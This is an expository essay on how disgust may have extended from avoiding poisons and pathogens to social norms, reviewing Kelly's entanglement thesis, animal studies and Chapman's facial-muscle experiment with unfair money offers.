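# How disgust spread from pathogens to social norms, and what this shows about the repurposing of innate drives

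## What disgust is and what it means to co-opt a drive

Disgust is the revulsion that people feel at faeces, vomit, rotting meat and open sores. It brings an urge to get away, sometimes nausea, and a recognisable expression, with a wrinkled nose, a raised upper lip and sometimes an open mouth. Researchers largely agree that it helps people avoid infection. They agree much less about the disgust people report at things that carry no germs, such as cheating, hypocrisy and racist remarks.

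The usual explanation for how disgust spread to social norms is co-option, in which an old bodily defence acquired a new function. The philosopher Daniel Kelly argues that human disgust formed when a system for detecting poisons merged with one for avoiding parasites (the entanglement thesis), and that the merged emotion was then co-opted to support social norms. If something like this happened, disgust is one example of a drive with a narrow set of built-in triggers coming to respond to new things. But "co-option" can refer to at least four different processes, and good evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

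### Distaste and core disgust

Newborns gape and shake their heads when they taste quinine, a bitter compound. So do rats and other primates, as Case and Stevenson report in *Evaluating the Presence of Disgust in Animals* (2024). This reaction is distaste, the innate rejection of bad-tasting substances, and taste alone triggers it. In *Disgust Talked About* (2014), Strohminger doubts many writers' view that distaste defends only against plant poisons, because babies also reject sour tastes, and sourness is a sign of the acids that bacteria leave in spoiled food.

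Core disgust is revulsion at things such as faeces, rot and vomit, together with a sense that they contaminate. Haidt, Rozin and colleagues argue in *Body, Psyche, and Culture* (1997) that it depends on what a thing is or where it has been, and has little to do with taste. Most Americans would refuse a fried cockroach without any idea of its flavour, and many hesitate over fudge in the shape of dog faeces or apple juice from a brand-new bedpan, although they know that both are clean. Haidt and colleagues offer a simple test to distinguish disgust from distaste. If a vegetable you dislike touches the potato on your plate, you still eat the potato, but if a cockroach touches it, you probably don't. Disgust, unlike distaste, involves contamination sensitivity, the tendency to treat whatever a disgusting thing has touched as disgusting too.

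The two reactions also appear at different ages. Distaste is present at birth, but disgust develops later, and toddlers will put almost anything in their mouths, including faeces. Strohminger dates the first disgust to about the age of three. Rozin, in *On The Origin of Disgust*, puts contamination sensitivity at four or five, and Haidt and colleagues put the full response at five to seven. Much of the difference probably arises because each writer counts a different reaction as disgust, since a child may refuse to handle dung well before refusing juice that a fly once touched.

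There is also no good evidence of contamination sensitivity in other species. In an experiment described by Case and Stevenson, bonobos watched researchers remove the visible faeces from slices of banana, then ate those slices as readily as clean ones. Young children, by contrast, reject a drink after an insect has been in it. Great apes avoid some filth (one chimpanzee wiped its foot with a stick), but they also groom sick companions and seem indifferent to blood and mucus.

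Disgust develops surprisingly late for a defense against disease. The developmental psychologist Josh Rottman points out in Nautilus' *Why We Love to Be Grossed Out* (2020) that small children need the most protection because their immune systems are immature, yet disgust appears at around the age when social biases form. To him, this suggests that disgust has a social purpose. Strohminger instead explains the delay by diet. Humans eat almost anything, so children must first learn which foods are normal locally, and early disgust would get in the way. Late onset alone doesn't show that disgust is a product of culture, since biological traits such as beards also appear long after birth.

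### The response and its triggers

An elicitor is anything that triggers an emotion, as distinct from the response itself. A dead rat and a corrupt judge can both elicit disgust. The response has several parts, including the feeling, facial expression, salivation, withdrawal and nausea, which do not always occur together.

The stomach normally contracts about three times a minute, a rhythm that electrodes on the abdomen can pick up. Disgusting sights can disturb this rhythm slightly, even in people who notice no nausea. Alladin, Judson and colleagues (2024), in *Review of the gastric physiology of disgust*, also describe an experiment with 25 participants that tested domperidone, an anti-nausea drug. When combined with paid exposure to disgusting pictures, the drug made people avoid the pictures less but did not change how disgusted they said they were. Children aged 5 to 13 show a different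 split, according to *Children aged 5–13 years show adult-like disgust avoidance, but not proto-nausea* (2024). They avoid disgusting images much as adults do, but their stomach rhythm stays normal.

Anyone who claims that a wrongful act produces "the same" disgust as a maggot therefore has to specify which part of the response is the same. This is unclear even for different kinds of bodily disgust. In two of the studies that Alladin and colleagues review, with 12 and 80 participants, films of bodily waste disturbed the stomach rhythm but films of wounds did not. An older experiment with 32 students did find an effect of photographs of mutilation. These samples are small, and Alladin and colleagues call for larger ones, but it is possible that a new elicitor sometimes triggers only part of the old response.

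### From the mouth to the social order

In 1872, Charles Darwin tied disgust primarily to taste and secondarily to smell, touch and sight. He noticed that a smear of soup on a man's beard looks disgusting although the soup itself does not, which is hard to explain by taste. In 1941, the psychiatrist Andras Angyal shifted the focus to the waste products of human and animal bodies and the fear of taking them in by mouth. Rozin and Fallon combined these ideas in *A Perspective on Disgust* (1987), defining disgust as "revulsion at the prospect of oral incorporation of offensive objects" and making contamination part of the definition.

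From 1993 Paul Rozin, Jonathan Haidt and Clark McCauley built this into the account that most later work either uses or attacks. In their account, core disgust grew out of distaste and protects the mouth from certain foods, animals and body products. But when Haidt and colleagues asked Americans what disgusted them, people also named sexual acts, surgery, deformity and corpses, which a defence of the mouth cannot explain. Rozin, Haidt and McCauley proposed that all of these remind people that they are animals and will die, and that disgust had come to protect the body's dignity as well as its health. They called this animal-reminder disgust.

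Disgust then extends from the body to other people. Americans are reluctant to wear a stranger's old clothes, and laundering helps only a little. Several hundred students rated a laundered second-hand sweater against a new one on a 100-point scale, according to slides from a talk by Rozin that Insight Cruises published. The sweater lost 20 points if its previous owner was simply a man, 33 if he had been in an accident, 57 if he was a murderer and 61 if he had tuberculosis. A murderer therefore lowered the rating almost as much as an infectious disease did. The last stage in the sequence is moral disgust, which people report feeling at a wrongdoer or a wrongful act and which, on this account, protects the social order.

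Haidt and colleagues explain this spread by treating disgusting things as a loose family with a central member, such as half a cockroach in a sandwich. Other things join by resembling it in some respect. Sex, like eating, involves taking organic matter into the body, and a corpse smells like bad meat. Human societies also need to reject many things besides food, including people who break their rules, and disgust already provided a way to reject things. Haidt and colleagues left open whether biological or cultural evolution put it to this wider use.

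The animal-reminder step has attracted the heaviest criticism. Animals breathe, run, sleep and look after their young, and nobody finds it disgusting that humans do too. Tybur, Lieberman and colleagues, in *Disgust* (2013), add that the idea is circular, because the only evidence that urinating reminds us of our animal nature and breathing does not is that urinating disgusts us. They also observe that many species avoid their own dead, presumably without thinking about mortality. Tybur and Lieberman, in *Animal reminders, pathogens, and sex*, ask the reader to imagine a 25-year-old man considering sex with his sister, and then with an equally attractive stranger. The act is just as animal in both cases, but only sex with his sister is likely to revolt him. Jarrett (2016), in *Psychologists said it's disgusting to be reminded that you are an animal*, reported a direct test in which risks of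 infection disgusted people but reminders of being an animal did not.

In *On The Expansion Of Disgust*, Rozin and Haidt concede that blood and corpses carry more disease than their early papers allowed, but they still point to cases that carry none, such as the sight of a man taking out his glass eye. The glass eye shows that infection doesn't explain everything, but it doesn't show that fear of death explains the rest. The broader claim, that disgust began with the body and gained other triggers later, holds up fairly well against these objections, and Tybur and Lieberman share a version of it. Rozin and Haidt admit, though, that nobody has yet described how and when the expansions happened.

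### Adaptation, exaptation and byproduct

Evolutionary biologists use three terms for how a trait relates to its present use. An adaptation is a trait that natural selection shaped for that use. Distaste is an example, since animals that spat out toxic plants survived more often than those that swallowed them.

An exaptation is a trait that is now useful for something other than what selection originally favoured it for. Feathers are the standard example. Dinosaurs that could not fly had them, probably for warmth or display, and flight came later. Rozin and Haidt prefer to call much the same idea "preadaptation", an older word they take from the biologist Ernst Mayr.

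A byproduct is a side effect of a trait that selection favoured for another reason. The red colour of blood is an example. Selection favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen, and haemoglobin happens to be red.

These categories can apply to one trait at different times. Once feathers helped animals to fly, selection reshaped them for flight, so a modern wing feather is an exaptation by origin and an adaptation in its details. Tybur and Lieberman propose that sexual disgust has a similar history. It began as disgust at pathogens, they suggest, and selection then modified it to deter sex with close relatives without deterring handshakes or shared meals. Someone who thinks that disgust at cheats is a byproduct makes a much weaker claim, which is that the old response is set off by something that resembles its usual triggers, whether or not anyone ever benefited from this.

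Tybur and colleagues complain, with some justice, that writers on disgust often say "co-opted" without saying which of these possibilities they mean. They require a claim of evolved function to name the conditions that recurred over many generations and show that the response would have dealt with them.

### Four processes called co-option

Each of the following processes could give disgust a new object, and several can operate together. For example, a society might supply a rule and parents might teach it with a grimace, while the child learns it using brain circuits that evolved for nausea. The question in each case is which process extended disgust to the new object.

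In **genetic change over generations**, selection alters the disgust system itself, so that people are born disposed to develop a reaction their ancestors lacked. Rozin lists four kinds of evidence for such change: the trait appears at or soon after birth, other primates have it, someone has traced a path from genes to the trait, or differences in it run in families for genetic reasons. The last is the weakest, since reading ability is partly heritable even though writing is an invention. By these criteria, the evidence is very strong for distaste but weak for core disgust. Rozin finds the case for the later expansions weaker still, although he leans towards thinking that pathogen avoidance did evolve biologically. Usefulness alone doesn't show that disgust evolved biologically, since fire and antibiotics also protect people from microbes but did not evolve that way.

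A closer fit between the reaction and an ancestral problem would be stronger evidence. Tybur and Lieberman reason that women, who invest more in each child, should be choosier about sex and so more easily disgusted by it. In surveys, women do report far more sexual disgust than men, and the gap is much bigger than for moral offences. This supports their view, but not decisively, because most societies also teach girls and boys different things about sex.

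**Cultural selection of norms.** Rules and customs compete, and those that draw on disgust may spread further or last longer than those that don't, without any genetic change. Historical evidence for this process would be a norm that changed too fast for genes to be responsible, or a set of old rules in which those backed by disgust outlasted comparable ones that weren't. Rozin remarks that cultural origins are easier to document than biological ones because they are recent and often left written records. Differences between societies also provide evidence. Case and Stevenson cite accounts of small-scale societies in which people ate putrid meat and maggots, often by preference and with little sign of illness. They suspect that even these people rejected some kinds of rotten meat, so the accounts show that culture changes what disgusts people, but not that it created the emotion.

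**Reuse of brain tissue.** A brain circuit that handles one task may come to handle another, and theories of neural reuse hold that this happens in much of the brain. Strohminger cites several imaging studies in which descriptions of moral violations activated areas associated with physical disgust. This overlap is some evidence of reuse, but any area large enough to show up on a scan contains many circuits and takes part in many tasks. The evidence would be stronger if moral violations and physically disgusting things produced the same fine-grained pattern of activity, and if damage to the tissue impaired both reactions. Even that would not show whether genes, upbringing or both had produced the overlap.

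**Learning within one life** is the easiest of the four to demonstrate, because an experimenter can watch it happen. Case and Stevenson describe experiments in which rats ate an unfamiliar food with either lactose, which gives them cramps, or lithium chloride, which makes them nauseous. Both groups later avoided the food, but only the rats that had felt nausea also gaped at it, as they would at something bitter. An innate response had acquired a new trigger without any change in genes or custom. Learning can also weaken the link between trigger and response, as *Parents Develop Long‐Term Disgust Habituation* (2026) found in people who had spent long enough changing nappies.

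Learning's contribution to ordinary human disgust is harder to establish. Rozin and Fallon once suggested that disgust might begin with toilet training, and Rozin notes that a sufficiently motivated researcher could probably find out how far this is true. Children who grew up without human care should provide evidence, but two accounts of Lucien Malson's book about them contradict each other. Haidt and colleagues write that Malson's review of about fifty such children found none with any sign of disgust. Strohminger, who cites Malson at second hand, writes that feral children do show disgust, and uses this as an argument against the toilet-training theory.

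## Poison and parasites: how two avoidance systems may have become one emotion

Rozin and colleagues trace disgust to distaste, and therefore to the mouth. Other researchers, such as Valerie Curtis, see it as the human version of the infection avoidance that many animals show, in which eating is only one of several dangers. Kelly (2015) argues in *Disgust, Racism and the Moral-Conventional Distinction* that each camp is partly right. Kelly defended the entanglement thesis, which holds that disgust has both origins, in a dissertation, *Projectivism psychologized*, and then in the book *Yuck!* (2011).

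### Two mechanisms with different jobs

The poison monitor controls what an animal swallows. A bitter taste triggers it, as does any food that has made the animal ill before. The animal then gapes, spits or feels nauseous, and stops eating. Gaping helps push food out of the mouth, and vomiting expels food the animal has already swallowed.

Parasite avoidance has a broader function: it protects the animal from disease whether or not food is involved. Germs are invisible, so the mechanism has to rely on signs that usually accompany them. Kelly lists rotten fruit, spoiled meat, faeces, and people who are feverish, sneezing or visibly disfigured. The animal reacts by keeping away. Humans also have a lasting sense that whatever they are avoiding is tainted, and they pay close attention to what it has touched.

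Both mechanisms produce many false alarms because mistakenly eating a bad meal may kill an animal, while mistakenly rejecting a safe one only leaves it hungry for a while.

### Evidence from other animals

Kelly's argument depends on both mechanisms existing separately in other species. Other species certainly avoid both poisons and parasites. Case and Stevenson report that the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, avoids harmful bacteria and toxins that taste bitter to humans. Fruit flies will not lay eggs on carnivore faeces that contain dangerous bacteria, and elephants will not drink water with faeces in it. Red foxes usually eat dead hoofed animals quickly, but they leave the carcass of another carnivore for days or weeks, by which time it carries less risk of parasites.

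It is less clear that separate mechanisms guard against poison and parasites. The roundworm detects both dangers with its chemical senses. In rats, a bout of nausea can make a harmless food trigger the gape, so the reaction to bitterness could acquire new triggers long before humans existed. Kelly's strongest support comes from animals that avoid infection when there is nothing to eat. Spiny lobsters, for example, stay out of dens that hold a lobster with a contagious virus. One observer told Case and Stevenson that several male chimpanzees approached a female on heat to mate with her, saw faeces all over her back and recoiled. None of these animals was tasting anything, although nobody can rule out that the chimpanzees felt sick.

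Experiments with chimpanzees have found only mild avoidance of faeces. Sarabian, Ngoubangoye and MacIntosh (2017), in *Avoidance of biological contaminants through sight, smell and touch in chimpanzees*, offered 20 animals pieces of banana on a realistic papier-mâché model of faeces. The chimpanzees ate 89% of these pieces and 91% of those on plain foam. When a pink model was also on offer, they still ate the banana on the brown one but tended to leave it until last. They fed in 83% of trials with the smell of real faeces and 93% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

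Touch had a much larger effect. In another of the experiments, 42 chimpanzees reached into a box, without seeing inside, for banana placed on either rope or soft, damp dough. They ate it in 91% of trials with rope and 54% with dough. Damp, soft surfaces suit many microbes, so this looks like avoidance of infection, but the chimpanzees may just have found the dough unfamiliar. *Divergent strategies in faeces avoidance between two cercopithecoid primates* (Sarabian et al., 2020) reports that two monkey species also responded differently to the sight and smell of faeces. Mandrills ate less, while long-tailed macaques handled their food more.

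These results show that primates avoid contaminants to some degree, but they provide little evidence about whether the avoidance shares anything with the response to a bad taste, because the experiments measured how the animals fed and moved. Filming their faces would be a better test. If chimpanzees gape at bitter food but never at faeces that they refuse to touch, that would support Kelly's claim that the mechanisms are separate in other apes. If they gape at both, any merger is older than the human line.

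### Why meat might have joined them

Kelly proposes that the two mechanisms combined because human ancestors began to eat more meat, which they probably often scavenged. Rotten meat can make the eater sick and can carry parasites, so both mechanisms are relevant to it. Vultures can eat it because their stomach acid kills many harmful bacteria. According to the philosopher Cochrane's review of *Yuck!* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly argues that humans began eating meat too recently to have evolved a digestive system like that of other carrion eaters, and that combining the two avoidance mechanisms they already had was a quicker solution.

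Some evidence fits this idea. Other great apes eat little meat and do not scavenge, and their disgust is much weaker than humans'. *Cultural and biological evolutionary perspectives on disgust* cites Daniel Fessler and Carlos Navarrete, who noted that people acquire aversions to meat more easily than to other foods, and that meat is more often taboo.

But putrid meat seems to have been a weaker threat than the argument requires, since the small-scale societies that ate it did so without much illness. Case and Stevenson also suggest a later pressure that could have strengthened disgust even if meat played no part. From about 11,000 years ago, farming brought people into crowded settlements and close contact with herds, and new infectious diseases spread among them.

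The argument also doesn't explain why the two mechanisms merged. A diet of risky meat explains why both would react to the same object, but an ancestor with two separate mechanisms that both responded well to a rotting carcass would have been just as safe as one with a single combined mechanism. Kelly needs some further reason why selection joined them, such as an advantage in reusing existing machinery, and nobody has shown that there was one.

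### Gaping at things nobody would eat

The best evidence for the thesis is that disgust often includes reactions that do no good. Someone who looks at an infected wound may grimace as if to spit and feel slightly sick, without having thought of eating it. Nausea doesn't keep germs off the skin, and opening one's mouth near a sneezing stranger can let germs in.

Kelly, in *Cast in a Bad Light or Reflected in a Dark Mirror?*, calls disgust a "kludge", an engineer's word for a clumsy solution built from whatever parts were available. The nausea and the gape come from the poison monitor, and the sense of contamination comes from parasite avoidance. Poisonous things and infectious things don't reliably occur together, but since the two systems merged, anything that triggers disgust sets off all of these reactions, whether or not each one is useful.

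Kelly finds the same poor fit in reverse when people treat a food that upsets the stomach as if it could contaminate other things. This example is weaker because bacteria in bad food do spread to whatever the food touches, and so do many poisons.

A sceptic could also argue that the nausea is useful when a companion vomits after a shared meal, because feeling sick may help a person expel the same bad food. That wouldn't explain nausea at sores. The small studies of stomach rhythm have produced conflicting results for wounds, so it is uncertain how often people feel sick at things that have nothing to do with food.

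### A fixed response with changeable triggers

Humans live in deserts, rainforests and tundra, and the poisons and parasites differ in each, so a fixed list of dangerous things would serve people badly. Kelly argues that people are born ready to find a core set of things disgusting and learn the rest, while the response itself stays much the same. For example, someone who reads *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the meat-packing industry, at an impressionable age may for life feel the same nausea at steak as at anything else disgusting.

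As Cochrane reads the book, the merger matters for what comes later mainly because parasite avoidance supplied a wide and adjustable range of triggers, while the poison monitor supplied a strong response that other people can recognise. The combined emotion is easy to recruit for a new purpose, as the co-opt thesis requires, because it can attach to almost anything and everyone nearby can see when it has. This account separates the two systems a little too neatly, though. The poison monitor is adjustable too, since one bad meal can put a person off a food for years.

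People recognise disgust in others mainly from the face. The gape originally helped to expel food, but because it is largely involuntary and hard to fake, it also gives other people reliable information about what to avoid. Cochrane contrasts Kelly's account with one based on the work of Robert Frank, in which displaying an emotion convinces others that a person is committed to acting in a certain way, and so influences what they do. Kelly's account is more cooperative, because everyone benefits when their neighbours stay healthy and so has a reason to warn them about spoiled meat.

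Kelly goes further and claims that observers "catch" disgust. A child who sees a parent gape at a snail recognises the expression, begins to feel disgusted too, and comes to find snails disgusting. The child can later pass this disgust on by gaping at a snail in front of someone else. Over generations, neighbouring societies can come to find very different things disgusting, although few of their members have ever been ill from any of them. Mistaken disgust is also hard to correct, because people who refuse to eat snails never find out that snails are safe.

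Cochrane doubts the strong form of this claim. An observer may copy a grimace, and even feel brief disgust, without treating the object as disgusting from then on. There is better evidence that children take emotional cues about things from their caregivers, and Cochrane thinks this is probably enough for Kelly's purposes. Tybur and Lieberman (2015), who hold a different theory of disgust, also accept that people can learn to treat something as a sign of infection by watching others react to it. The most useful experiment would test whether the learned disgust lasts. Children would watch an adult gape in disgust at an unfamiliar but harmless food. Some weeks later, with the adult gone, the experimenter would see whether they refused the food and whether they also refused a biscuit it had touched.

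### One mechanism or still two?

Cochrane's main objection is that the more clearly Kelly's evidence separates poison monitoring from parasite avoidance, the less reason there is to think that they form one emotion. The two seem separable even in humans. People wrinkle their faces at the thought of eating something foul and feel their skin crawl at the thought of touching it, and either reaction can happen without the other. They also develop years apart.

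Kelly can reply that separate mechanisms in rats and lobsters suggest what distant ancestors were like, which is compatible with a single mechanism in people today. But this reply depends on what counts as a single mechanism, and Cochrane is right that Kelly's book is vague about this. In a later chapter, Kelly says more definitely that triggering disgust reliably activates the whole set of reactions. That is probably too strong. One clear exception is children who avoid disgusting pictures much as adults do but whose stomachs keep a normal rhythm.

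A looser version, in which each reaction only makes the others more likely, gets some support from the domperidone experiment. The drug changed how much people avoided disgusting pictures, which it should not have done if the stomach played no part in avoiding things that nobody is going to eat. The experiment needs repeating on a larger scale, preferably with a measure of how people respond to contamination. If a drug against nausea also made people more willing to wear a sick stranger's sweater, the two mechanisms would be linked in the way Kelly proposes. Cochrane's doubts would look justified if the drug changed only what people were willing to eat.

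### Could better reasoning have done the same?

Cochrane also offers an alternative that needs no second mechanism. Perhaps humans began with a single response to bad tastes and then became clever enough to apply it more widely. An ancestor who worked out that dung makes people ill could have come to gag at dung. This would explain why disgust develops late, since small children can't yet reason in this way. It would also explain why bonobos eat banana once the visible faeces are gone, as they presumably don't think about invisible traces. Case and Stevenson similarly treat nausea as the basis of all disgust and attribute its wide range in humans partly to the ability to imagine contamination.

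The stronger reply is that worms and fruit flies avoid infection without any real reasoning. Humans very likely inherited some mechanism of this kind, and it would be odd if they had lost it and then rebuilt it by reasoning. Another reply is that reasoning has little effect on disgust, as when people hesitate to drink juice from a brand-new bedpan. If reasoning had extended the response, it should also be able to withdraw it. This argument is weaker because habits often outlast the reasons for them.

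Following the same children from about the age of three could help to choose between these views. Researchers would record when each child began to understand that something invisible can remain in a drink, and when each began to refuse a drink that had held an insect. If the refusal came first, that would favour Kelly's view, while the opposite order would favour Cochrane's.

Much of Kelly's later argument would hold even if Cochrane were right, because a single response that people can attach to new things by reasoning or learning also has a fixed form and changeable triggers. One can therefore think that social norms recruited disgust without accepting the entanglement thesis.

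### Sour milk

Strohminger, who doubts that disgust has any single core, directs the objection about sour tastes partly at Kelly. If distaste already protected against spoiled food before any merger, the two jobs Kelly assigns to separate systems overlapped from the start.

Kelly can accept most of this. Kelly elsewhere describes the poison mechanism as protection against anything likely to cause food poisoning, which includes spoiled milk as well as toxic berries. One mechanism would then guard against harm from swallowing something and the other against harm from catching something, and "poison monitor" would just be a bad name. But this reply raises a problem, because a monitor that already detected spoiled food would have needed less help when human ancestors began eating meat. Kelly's best answer is probably that meat left in the open tends to turn putrid rather than sour, so a dislike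 of sourness gives little warning.

It is also unclear whether babies reject sourness because of bacteria. Unripe fruit is sour too, and yogurt is sour but safe. Comparing species could help test the idea. Plant-eaters, which constantly encounter bitter toxins, tolerate bitterness better than meat-eaters do. If the dislike of sourness evolved as a defense against bacteria, scavengers with powerful stomach acid should likewise tolerate sour food better than related animals that eat fresh meat.

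### Eating and touching

In *Consumption, contact and copulation* (2018), Lieberman, Billingsley and Patrick propose that people estimate the value of eating something separately from the value of touching it, rather than relying on a single system for avoiding pathogens. In their account, a low estimate of either value can produce disgust. Separate estimates are useful because hunger should make a person more willing to eat doubtful meat, but not more willing to embrace a feverish stranger. Similarly, parents have to touch mucus when they wipe their children's noses, but this is no reason for them to eat stale fish.

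*The skin crawls, the stomach turns*, a paper on ectoparasites and pathogens, proposes that humans may have a separate defence against parasites such as ticks and lice, one that relies on skin sensations and grooming. These parasites actively pursue a host and attach to its skin, so disgust is of limited use against them. Many mammals eat the ticks and fleas they catch while grooming, which suggests that they don't find them disgusting. If this proposal is right, the crawling skin that Cochrane describes may belong to a defence that never merged with the poison monitor.

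Kelly's best reply is that separate estimates can still produce the same response, much as a smoke detector and a heat detector can set off the same alarm. People do sometimes gape at things they might touch but would never eat. This reply preserves the part of the thesis that later recruitment depends on, a recognisable response with many possible triggers, but the merger would then cover only that response, and the estimates leading to it would remain separate.

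Testing hungry people could show how far the two systems have merged. Sarabian and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who had gone without food raised their upper lips less at pictures of unpalatable food. Hunger presumably doesn't make infected skin safer to touch, so if hungry people also react less to pictures of infected skin, eating and touching share more than a final response. If hunger weakens only the reaction to food, Lieberman, Billingsley and Patrick are probably right that the two estimates are separate.

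## Unfair offers in a money game: does a wrong produce the response to a bad taste?

Kelly and Rozin disagree about where disgust came from, but both think it later spread to wrongdoing. People call cheating disgusting, but this is weak evidence for that spread, because the word may be a metaphor, like "thirst" in "a thirst for knowledge". In 2009 Hanah Chapman and colleagues at the University of Toronto therefore measured people's facial reactions. Writers cite their experiment more often than any other for the view that moral disgust originated in the response to bad tastes.

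### Three experiments on one muscle

Facial electromyography records the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin and can detect movements too slight to see. Chapman's team recorded from the area around the levator labii, a muscle beside the nose. Activity there raises the upper lip and wrinkles the nose, as in the usual expression of disgust.

In the first experiment, 27 people drank small samples of bitter, salty and sour liquids, water, and a sweet drink of similar intensity. The unpleasant drinks activated the muscle more than the sweet one, which had no more effect than water. In the second, 18 people looked at photographs of things such as faeces, injuries and insects. These also activated the muscle, but equally unpleasant photographs of sad scenes did not.

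The third experiment used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Sixteen people each responded to 20 proposals for splitting $10. An algorithm generated all the proposals, but ten were presented as coming from human partners and ten from a computer. They ranged from an even split to $9 for the proposer and $1 for the participant.

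After each round, participants rated how well photographs of seven facial expressions matched their feelings. Using photographs avoided the word "disgusted", which English speakers often use when they are angry. A separate group had matched the disgusted face to labels such as "tasting something bad" in 85% of their answers, and matched the angry face to them in 4%.

Participants accepted every even split and refused 73% of the $1 offers. As the offers got worse, participants' ratings of the disgusted, angry and sad faces all rose, and disgust rose most. The muscle was more active when they saw a $1 offer than when they saw a $3 or $5 offer. Its activity correlated with rated disgust at 0.61, but with anger at only 0.14 and sadness at 0.05. Jarrett (2009), in *Yuk! Unfairness really does leave a bad taste in the mouth*, took this to mean that the bad taste is more than a metaphor.

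The team ranked each person's 20 rounds from least to most disgusting, averaged the muscle activity at each rank across all 16 people, and then correlated the averages. Averaging removes most of the noise, so the correlation of 0.61 overstates how closely the muscle follows disgust in any one person. With only 20 points, the difference between the correlations for disgust and anger is also uncertain. If the two correlations were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. They aren't, because they come from the same recordings, so that figure is only a rough guide.

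The evidence on refusals separates disgust from anger even less. Jarrett reported that anger had no link with refusing an offer, but anger's correlation with refusal was 0.58 and narrowly missed statistical significance, compared with a correlation of 0.70 for disgust.

### From a shared movement to a shared origin

Chapman's team reasoned that raising the lip and wrinkling the nose originally helped to keep harmful substances out of the mouth and nose. If bad tastes, contaminants and unfair offers all produce this movement, and the movement accompanies disgust more than anger, then unfairness probably activates the older system for rejecting food, which must have taken on a social role at some point.

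The weak step is the inference from the facial movement to the system behind it. Rozin, Haidt and Fincher criticised it in a reply in the same issue of *Science*, which MindBlog's *From oral to moral* (2009) quotes at length. They distinguish an "output program", which includes the facial expression, from an evaluation system, which includes a judgment about the object, a feeling and the idea of contamination. Bitterness triggers the output directly, whereas a cockroach triggers the evaluation first, which results in full disgust. They also allow for an indirect, metaphorical route to the same output. We can't tell from a raised lip which route an unfair offer took, so the movement could reflect, in a phrase that Jarrett quotes, "'the same' disgust, or just some common elements in the output system". Rozin, Haidt and Fincher wanted studies that also measured feelings, judgments and ideas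 of contamination.

*Temporal Dynamics of Disgust and Morality* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2013) repeats Rozin's comparison of the spread of disgust to the reuse of the mouth, which evolved for eating and is now also used for speaking. Speaking doesn't make anyone hungry, though, and a grimace could likewise have come to show disapproval without bringing nausea or contamination sensitivity with it.

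The movements may also have differed. In a later experiment with 18 people, Chapman's group found that the expression of distaste involved raising the upper lip but not wrinkling the nose. The 2009 recordings came from an area involved in both movements, so drinkers and players could have produced similar signals with somewhat different expressions. Some psychologists also doubt that any facial movement belongs to a single emotion.

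Even if unfair offers do trigger the whole disgust response, which is ancient, its connection with unfairness could be recent. Students in Toronto could have learned to grimace at unfairness from parents who grimaced at it, much as rats learn to gape at a food that once made them sick. An experiment on adults can't distinguish such learning from a cultural or genetic change.

### Disgust at a computer

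Participants reacted almost identically to offers from people and from the computer, both in what they accepted and in how they felt, so Chapman's team pooled the two. This similarity makes it doubtful that the response was moral, because a computer can't be greedy. Participants may have just disliked getting $1 when they had hoped for $5. But people sometimes treat machines as if they were people, and some participants may have blamed whoever programmed the computer.

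The result is especially awkward for Chapman's later theory. *A Component Process Model of Disgust, Anger, and Moral Judgment* proposes that people feel anger at an act's bad consequences and disgust at the bad character it reveals. A computer has no character, so its offers should have produced less disgust than a person's. The theory also holds that disgust is useful because it makes people keep away from wrongdoers they are unlikely to change, but there is little evidence yet that moral disgust has this effect. In the only direct test Chapman cites, anger predicted avoiding a wrongdoer and disgust did not, although Chapman suspects the wording of the question favoured anger.

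If participants were reacting to a bad deal, the experiment would still be some evidence of reuse, since a bad deal is neither poisonous nor infectious. But the response to bad tastes would have spread to disappointing outcomes in general, with no special connection to norms. Researchers could test this by having participants with no money at stake watch a stranger receive $1 out of $10. If the muscle still responded, and responded less when everyone knew a lottery had set the split, disappointment would be a poor explanation.

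Disgust also seems to do little to make people refuse offers. *Negative incidental emotions augment fairness sensitivity* describes an experiment that primed 83 people with disgust, sadness or neutral material. They refused 36% of offers after disgust, 35% after sadness and 33% after neutral material. The sadness figure did not differ reliably from either of the others.

### Unfairness, harm and impurity

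Later studies of facial responses suggest that the response depends on the type of wrong. *Determining neurophysiological responses to physical and moral disgust elicitors* (Hawkins, Ypsilanti and Examilioti, 2025) reviewed 44 studies published up to August 2022. None of the other studies it lists under facial electromyography used the money game, so they test the general idea but are not exact replications.

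In one paper, with 39 people, violations of purity norms produced the strongest facial disgust. These norms are rules about food, sex, the body or the sacred, and people treat breaking them as defiling. Unfairness came second, and harm produced expressions of anger. Another paper, with four experiments on 40 to 49 people each, found that physically disgusting pictures activated the levator labii but immoral pictures did not. Most of the immoral pictures showed harm, so the two papers are compatible. Chapman's team may have happened to choose one of the wrongs most likely to produce a disgusted expression.

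Two other experiments in the review give more support to a shared response. In one, with 90 people, a disgusted mood increased participants' facial disgust at immoral pictures, but an angry mood did not. In the other, 107 people in New Zealand, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom made similar faces at moral violations, so the expression is probably not just a local habit. But that study concentrated on purity, and many impure acts are also physically disgusting. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that disgust at impurity is close to core disgust, whereas the response to other wrongs may be closer to anger or fear.

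James Russell's group at Boston College is more sceptical. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, Kayyal, Pochedly and colleagues (2015) argue that most of the apparent link between disgust and moral judgment arises because people say "disgusting" when they mean that they are angry, and because many of the wrongs that researchers ask about involve blood, semen or something else that could carry disease.

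In the first study, 400 people each read one of 40 stories, then rated their own emotions and how moral the main character's action was. Anger predicted judgments of immorality slightly better than disgust did (correlations of 0.53 and 0.46). Controlling for the other emotion reduced the correlations to 0.36 for anger and 0.22 for disgust.

In the second study, 90 students read 22 stories. For each story, they picked the one word that best described their reaction and rated its strength. Disgust averaged 1.9 on a scale up to 7 for stories with a possible source of infection, and 0.2 for the others. Across the stories, disgust was almost uncorrelated with immorality (0.08). This design probably underestimates moral disgust, because anyone who was mainly angry and slightly disgusted would have scored zero for disgust.

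Neither explanation fits Chapman's experiment well. Participants rated photographs of faces, so they had no chance to use the word loosely, and an offer of $1 involves no body fluids. An unfair offer is therefore a better test than most of the stories researchers have used. But Kayyal and colleagues do show that the money game result may be weak evidence about wrongdoing in general.

### The timing of brain activity

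Researchers have also used event-related potentials to compare how quickly the brain reacts to wrongs and to physically disgusting things. These are changes in the brain's electrical activity, recorded from the scalp and averaged over many presentations of a picture or sentence. They show to within a few hundredths of a second when the brain distinguishes two kinds of thing, but only roughly where.

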